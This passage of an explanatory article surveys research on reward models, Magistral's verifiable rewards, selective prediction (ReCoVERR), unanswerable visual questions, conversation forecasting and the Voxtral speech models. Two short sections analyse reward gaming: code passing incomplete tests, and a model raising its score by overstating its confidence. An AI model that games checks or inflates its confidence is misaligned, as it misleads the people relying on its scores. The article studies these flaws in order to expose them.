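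The newer benchmark also separates models that scored almost the same on the original. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eurus-RM-7b and Starling-RM-34B scored 81.6 and 81.4 on the original, but 58.1 and 45.5 on RewardBench 2. The highest RewardBench 2 score in Malik and colleagues' own 2025 paper is 84.1. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also uses the benchmark, but leaves out the Ties category because that category doesn't suit a method that picks one winner.

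### Magistral: running the code instead of judging it

The mistake in the age function is hard to spot by reading the code but easy to find by running it with an age of 18. Verifiable rewards come from checks like this instead of a learned judgement. Mistral used them to train Magistral, a reasoning model to which Chandu was a core contributor.

Rastogi and colleagues gave each response up to 1.1 points. A response in the wrong format scored 0 and was not graded further, while the right format earned 0.1. A correct answer earned another 0.9. For maths, a program compared the final answer with the known one and accepted different ways of writing the same expression. For code, the response had to pass all 20 randomly chosen tests. A response earned another 0.1 if the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language, a reward added because early versions of the model mixed English,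 Chinese and Russian. Responses lost up to 0.1 as they approached the maximum length.

These numbers don't show by themselves whether a response was good for that problem. A correct answer to an easy problem is unremarkable. Magistral therefore uses a version of group relative policy optimisation, which has the model answer each problem several times and compares the results. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

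$$A_i=r_i-\mu$$

If four responses earn 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.55. The two correct responses have an advantage of +0.45 and become more likely, while the two wrong ones have −0.45 and become less likely. The team then rescales the advantages across a larger batch. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, so the team drops the group because the model would learn nothing from it.

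Problems that are too easy or too hard therefore waste computing time. The team started with 699,000 maths problems and kept 38,000, removing those with unsuitable formats and those that a model never or nearly always solved.

Magistral's training also leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rastogi and colleagues found that the model drifted a long way even with the penalty, and that keeping a second copy for comparison wasn't worth the compute. The penalty is also less necessary here, because a reward model can become unreliable when responses stop resembling its training data, but a program that compares two numbers works the same however the model reached its answer.

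On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, Magistral's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. The team calls this a gain of nearly 50%, meaning percentage points. It was a strong result for mid-2025. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which also learned to reason without worked examples from another model, had scored 71.0%, and the full DeepSeek-R1 had scored 79.8%. In an experiment with a smaller model, training only on maths also raised its score on a coding test from 22.7% to 38.3%. Magistral's score for following instructions hardly changed, from 86.8 to 87.4.

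### What a check can't score

A check rewards only what it measures. If none of the 20 tests uses an age of exactly 18, the faulty function earns full marks. A correct maths answer reached by bad reasoning also earns full marks, because the program checks only the result. Shang and colleagues therefore treat verifiable rewards, like reward models, as imperfect substitutes for the real goal.

Giving partial credit doesn't necessarily help. When Rastogi and colleagues rewarded code for the fraction of tests it passed, they discarded only a third as much data, but the final score on a coding benchmark was 2% lower. They suspected the model was learning from incorrect solutions. Shang and colleagues' theory offers a similar explanation, in which a model that produces half-right programs much more often than correct ones can converge on the half-right ones.

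Many tasks have no reference answer to compare a response with. Magistral's team removed problems that asked for a proof, because its program could only check a number or an expression. Such a program also can't check whether a summary is clear, advice is tactful, or a story is good. *Diffusion Reward Models* concludes that developers still depend on learned reward models for such general uses.

Some conversational requests also have requirements that can be checked automatically. One category of RewardBench 2 tests requests such as "Answer without the letter u". A very short program can check that perfectly, but the top-ranked reward model picked the right response only 66.3% of the time. Developers would do better to use automatic checks for the parts of a request that allow them and the reward model for the rest.

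For the rest, there may be no single right score. Annotators agree only about 63% of the time on one widely used set of preferences. Wang, He and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. Individual tastes are even harder to score. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of whether reward models can judge what a particular person would prefer, even the best model scored below 76% in every subject area.

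## Images and speech: when a model should answer

Several papers Chandu co-wrote at AI2 in 2023 and 2024 deal with whether a model should answer a question at all, mostly when the question is about an image. Reward models and automatic checks, by contrast, score an answer after the model has given it.

### Writing a story and answering questions about it

In an example from *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years "sketching designs" for a house. When the researchers asked about the designs, the model answered that the friends had sketched only one. The mistake is puzzling because people who can write a good story can nearly always answer simple questions about it.

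West, Lu and colleagues (Chandu was the tenth author) tested for this in two ways. In the selective test, a model first did a task such as continuing a dialogue, then had to pick the right response to the same kind of task from a list. In the interrogative test, models answered questions about text or images that a model had generated.

The selective test used 13 language datasets. On ten, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people at writing responses but did worse than people at choosing them, and on seven this was true of both models. Harder wrong options widened the gap. When GPT-4 had to choose the best summary of an article, it was always right if the other options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People did about equally well in both cases.

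The evidence on images is weaker. The best image generators at the time couldn't answer questions, so the team used Midjourney to make the pictures and other models to interpret them. Those models interpreted the pictures less well than people did, but since they hadn't made the pictures, this doesn't show that any model failed to understand its own work. The team also assumed, without testing, that ordinary people would make worse pictures than Midjourney, which seems a safe enough assumption.

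One explanation West and colleagues suggest is that training rewards a model for reproducing text, and rewards understanding only where it helps with that. This explanation fits later reasoning models such as Magistral less well, because their training also rewards correct answers. All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current models would perform. The study's practical advice is still useful, though, which is that developers should test separately whether a model can answer questions about the kind of work it produces.

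### Coverage and risk

If a model's answers can be fluent and wrong, one remedy is to let it decline when its confidence is low. Researchers call this selective prediction, and they judge it by two numbers:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{questions asked}}\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions answered}}$$

If a model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 4 of them wrong, its coverage is 40% and its risk is 10%. If it then answers 20 more and gets 2 wrong, its coverage rises to 60% and its risk stays at 10%.

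In the simplest version of selective prediction, a developer sets a tolerable level of risk, then uses questions with known answers to find the lowest confidence threshold that stays within it. A strict limit can make a model almost useless. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) set a risk limit of 10% for BLIP2, a vision-language model from 2023. The model then answered fewer than 4% of the questions in A-OKVQA, a test that requires common sense and outside knowledge about images, and withheld 94% of the answers it had got right.

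### ReCoVERR: a second look at the image

The ReCoVERR method looks for more evidence before the system declines to answer. Tejas Srinivasan worked on it as an intern at AI2. Chandu is listed last of the paper's seven authors, a position that often goes to a project's supervisor.

Suppose someone asks how many colours of tile a floor has, and BLIP2 answers "two" with confidence below the threshold. ReCoVERR turns the answer into the statement "the floor has two tile colours" and collects general descriptions of the image from an object detector and a captioning model. GPT-3.5 then writes ten related questions, such as what colours the tiles are, and BLIP2 answers them.

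A new answer counts as evidence only if it is reliable and relevant. At a 10% risk limit, it is reliable if BLIP2 is at least 90% confident in it. To test relevance, a language model estimates how probable the original statement would be if the evidence were true and if it were false, and the two estimates must differ by at least 0.2. "The tiles are red and white" should pass this test, but "there is a window" should not. If the accepted evidence makes the original statement at least 90% probable, the system gives the answer. Otherwise, it asks more questions, and it abstains after ten rounds.

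ReCoVERR can release or withhold an answer but can't correct one. In another example, the question was which flag matched the colours of a bus, and the model's tentative answer was the UK's. Its follow-up answers described the bus as yellow and blue, so the system rightly abstained, but it couldn't suggest the correct answers, Sweden or Ukraine.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared ReCoVERR with a plain confidence threshold on three models. These are the results on A-OKVQA, with an extra calibration step for InstructBLIP:

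| Model | Risk limit | Coverage, threshold only | Coverage, ReCoVERR | Risk, threshold only | Risk, ReCoVERR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 10% | 3.8% | 26.0% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 26.4% | 38.7% | 8.5% | 11.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 25.1% | 45.4% | 8.2% | 11.3% |
| BLIP2 | 20% | 24.1% | 47.3% | 14.9% | 21.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 20% | 56.6% | 65.0% | 17.5% | 18.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 59.3% | 72.7% | 16.5% | 19.5% |

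The abstract describes this as answering up to 20% more questions without losing accuracy. The 20% is in percentage points, and the error rate rose in every row of the table. With the error limit set at 10%, all three models exceeded it. The results at the 20% limit look better partly because the plain threshold had kept error rates somewhat below that limit. The figures for LLaVA-1.5 imply that about a third of its additional answers were wrong, although ReCoVERR is designed to keep that share to at most a fifth. On VQAv2, the second dataset, which has simpler questions, coverage rose by about 5 to 14 percentage points at the 10% limit.

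The follow-up questions helped LLaVA-1.5 more than BLIP2. For BLIP2 at the 10% limit, the general descriptions alone raised coverage to 23.5%, and the questions added only 2.5 points. For LLaVA-1.5, the descriptions raised it to 30.0%, and the questions added another 15.4 points.

The method depends heavily on calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Without extra calibration, BLIP2 was overconfident, so ReCoVERR accepted unreliable evidence and BLIP2 went furthest over the risk limit. Lowering the confidence required for evidence from 80% to 50% raised the calibrated BLIP2's risk from 16.1% to 28.4%. Calibration on one test also didn't fully carry over to OK-VQA, a similar set of questions, where the calibrated BLIP2 had a risk of 25.7% against a limit of 20%.

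Good calibration doesn't fix the problem that the model supplies the evidence for its own answer. If it misreads the colour of the tiles once, it may well do so again, and the second mistake will seem to confirm the first.

### Questions without an answer

ReCoVERR is meant for questions that the image can help to answer. It does not cover ambiguous questions or refusals on safety grounds, though RewardBench covers such refusals for reward models. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers ambiguous questions and several other kinds for which "I don't know" is the right response. Chandu is the first of its eight authors.

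They divide uncertainty into two types. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information, so more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the situation, as with a coin toss. For a photo of a busy café, their five categories might include questions like these:

| Category | Type | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Epistemic | What year did the café open? |
| Complexity | Epistemic | How many coffee beans are in the jar? |
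| Extraneous | Epistemic | What colour is the cat? (There is no cat.) |
| Temporal | Aleatoric | What will the waiter do next? |
| Ambiguity | Aleatoric | What is she drinking? (There are six women.) |

Ambiguity doesn't fit neatly into the second type, because the user knows which woman they mean and the model could remove the uncertainty by asking, much as in Chandu's earlier work on grounding. The scoring partly accounts for this, since a follow-up question can count as "I don't know".

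The dataset has about 178,000 questions on 95,800 images, and roughly half of the questions are unanswerable. For the missing-object category, the team used software to cut an object out of a photo and fill in the background. If the object is a cat, a question about it can be answered from the original photo but not from the edited one. For the other four categories, GPT-4 read a detailed caption and wrote one answerable and one unanswerable question. GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, sometimes failed on unanswerable questions it had written, a result the team compares to the generative AI paradox.

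One author checked 6,000 of the edited test examples and removed about 1,200, which suggests that the process is fairly error-prone. The training examples had no such check, so some are probably faulty too.

A 2024 paper by Yanai Elazar, Chandu and six colleagues also tests models by changing the input to see if the answer changes. They replaced part of a model's input with the matching part of another example, which should usually change the answer. As they gave GPT-3 more worked examples, its accuracy improved but it became less sensitive to these changes. A model can therefore score higher while still ignoring part of the question.

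### Scoring confidence

Ordinary accuracy treats a confident mistake and a hesitant one alike. Chandu and colleagues therefore proposed confidence-weighted accuracy, which gives each answer a score of

$$\begin{cases}a\,p & \text{if } a>0\\ -p & \text{if } a=0\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the model's confidence. At 90% confidence, a correct answer scores 0.9 and a wrong one scores −0.9. A wrong answer at 20% confidence scores only −0.2.

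Across the models they tested, this score rose with accuracy and fell with calibration error, as they had intended. But a model can raise its expected score by overstating its confidence whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.6\times0.6-0.4\times0.6=0.12$ if it reports 60% confidence, and $0.6-0.4=0.20$ if it reports 100%. This matters little for comparing models that never trained on the score, but the authors also suggest trying it as a training reward, where it could teach overconfidence.

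Existing models did poorly on the benchmark. GPT-4V got 71.7% on a small sample, and the best open model, LLaVA-1.6-34B, got 66.6%. The team then tried several ways of improving a weaker model, Qwen-VL-Chat:

| Version of Qwen-VL-Chat | Accuracy | Confidence-weighted accuracy | Calibration error for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 13.5 | 0.79 |
| Confidence threshold | 66.9 | 18.5 | 0.62 |
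| DPO on the new dataset | 69.3 | 19.4 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning on the new dataset | 78.6 | 49.4 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning on the new dataset and general instructions | 79.7 | 47.6 | 0.37 |

A threshold needs no training, but it helped much less than fine-tuning. The same process produced the training and test questions, so some of the benefit of fine-tuning may come from learning what GPT-4's unanswerable questions look like. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on UNK-VQA, a separate dataset with unanswerable questions, also rose, from 41.3% to 60.7%.

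Training LLaVA-1.5 only on the new dataset lowered its score on ordinary VQAv2 questions from 76.9 to 50.0. Adding general instruction data raised it to 77.4, which is a reason to mix the two. The effect on hallucinations, which Chandu puts first among her research aims, was uneven. After Qwen-VL-Chat was trained on the new dataset alone, the share of its responses containing hallucinations fell from 41% to 38% on one test, but its score on another test, AMBER, dropped from 87.7 to 81.3. The authors suspect that their dataset has too few questions about the properties of objects that aren't there.

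Users can remove some ambiguity by pointing to part of an image. In *Localized Symbolic Knowledge Distillation for Visual Commonsense Models*, Park, Hessel and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer questions about a marked region, so that a user needn't describe "the woman in the red jacket on the left". Chandu was third of 11 authors. The team used several models to describe 250,000 images and their regions, then had ChatGPT write questions, answers and reasons from the descriptions. People accepted only 45% of a sample, so the team trained a model on human ratings to filter the rest. Keeping the best-scoring fifth raised acceptance to 70%, and the final collection had a million examples. Training on it raised BLIP-2's score from 28.0% to 33.4% on a test that requires both the right answer and the right reason.

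### Forecasting how a conversation ends

Even a detailed photo can't settle what someone will do next, and neither can an unfinished conversation. In *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave language models partial conversations from eight datasets and asked how likely a particular outcome was, such as a sale, a donation to charity or a personal attack between Wikipedia editors. Chandu was the third of five authors.

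They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and the score avoids the weakness of confidence-weighted accuracy. For an event with a 60% chance, an honest forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.40.

GPT-4 scored 0.207 when the researchers used some past outcomes to adjust its forecasts, 8.5% better than always predicting each dataset's average outcome. Fine-tuning helped smaller models. A tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did 11% better than the untuned 70-billion version on the kinds of conversation it had trained on but, without any adjustment from past outcomes, only 0.7% better on unfamiliar kinds.

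GPT-4 also underestimated the chance of bad emotional outcomes, such as personal attacks, by about 11 percentage points, and the large Llama model by about 6. Sicilia and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences causes this, because people rating responses presumably dislike conflict, but they didn't test it directly. Preference training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the smaller Llama 2 chat model, which Meta also trained on human preferences, showed almost no such bias. Anyone using a model with this bias to warn moderators about a brewing argument would need to correct for it.

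### Voxtral and Voxtral TTS

At Mistral, Chandu has also worked on speech. *Voxtral* (July 2025) lists her among 14 core contributors and describes two open-weight models that take speech or text as input and answer in text.

Voxtral's encoder processes a recording in 30-second chunks and produces 50 units for each second of audio. An adapter compresses these to 12.5 per second, and a language decoder generates the answer from them. The adapter reduces 40 minutes of audio from 120,000 units to 30,000, which just fits within the decoder's limit of about 32,000 tokens.

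The team trained the models on two kinds of example. In one, a transcript follows the matching audio, and in the other, the text continues from where the audio stops. A model trained only on the first kind transcribed well but could answer almost no spoken questions. A model trained only on the second kind answered questions well, but its word error rate in transcription was nearly 60%. An even mixture gave good results on both tasks.

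Most existing speech tests measured transcription or translation, so the team made three new ones by turning written benchmarks into speech: GSM8K (school maths problems), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and MMLU (academic subjects). The larger model, Voxtral Small, scored 89.7% on GSM8K, 79.4% on TriviaQA and 74.3% on MMLU. GPT-4o mini Audio, a comparable OpenAI model, scored 90.8%, 83.7% and 72.6%.

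Neither *Voxtral* nor the later paper on Voxtral TTS includes a test of uncertainty or abstention, even though an unclear recording can make a question as hard to answer as a missing object in a photo can. Voxtral's training includes a "preference alignment" stage, which uses DPO, a method of training on preferred responses, but the paper doesn't present itself as alignment research. In the more effective version of this stage, the model generates two responses and a reward model ranks them using a transcript of the audio. The team noticed fewer hallucinations in the smaller model afterwards, but only through informal inspection. Voxtral Small's answers also improved, but its transcription became slightly worse, so the team released Voxtral Small without this stage.

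*Voxtral TTS*, from March 2026, describes a model that turns text into speech in nine languages. Chandu is one of 21 core contributors. The model can imitate a voice from a three-second sample. For each short slice of speech, one part of the model predicts a token that mainly carries the content, and a second part fills in the acoustic detail. In blind comparisons of imitated voices, native speakers preferred it to the commercial model ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 68.4% of the time. In a separate comparison of the companies' standard voices, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS beat Voxtral TTS about 63 to 65% of the time.

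The team used DPO here too, mainly to make the speech match the text and the speaker more closely. The model then invented and skipped fewer words. Its word error rate fell from 4.08% to 0.83% in German but rose from 3.39% to 4.99% in Hindi.
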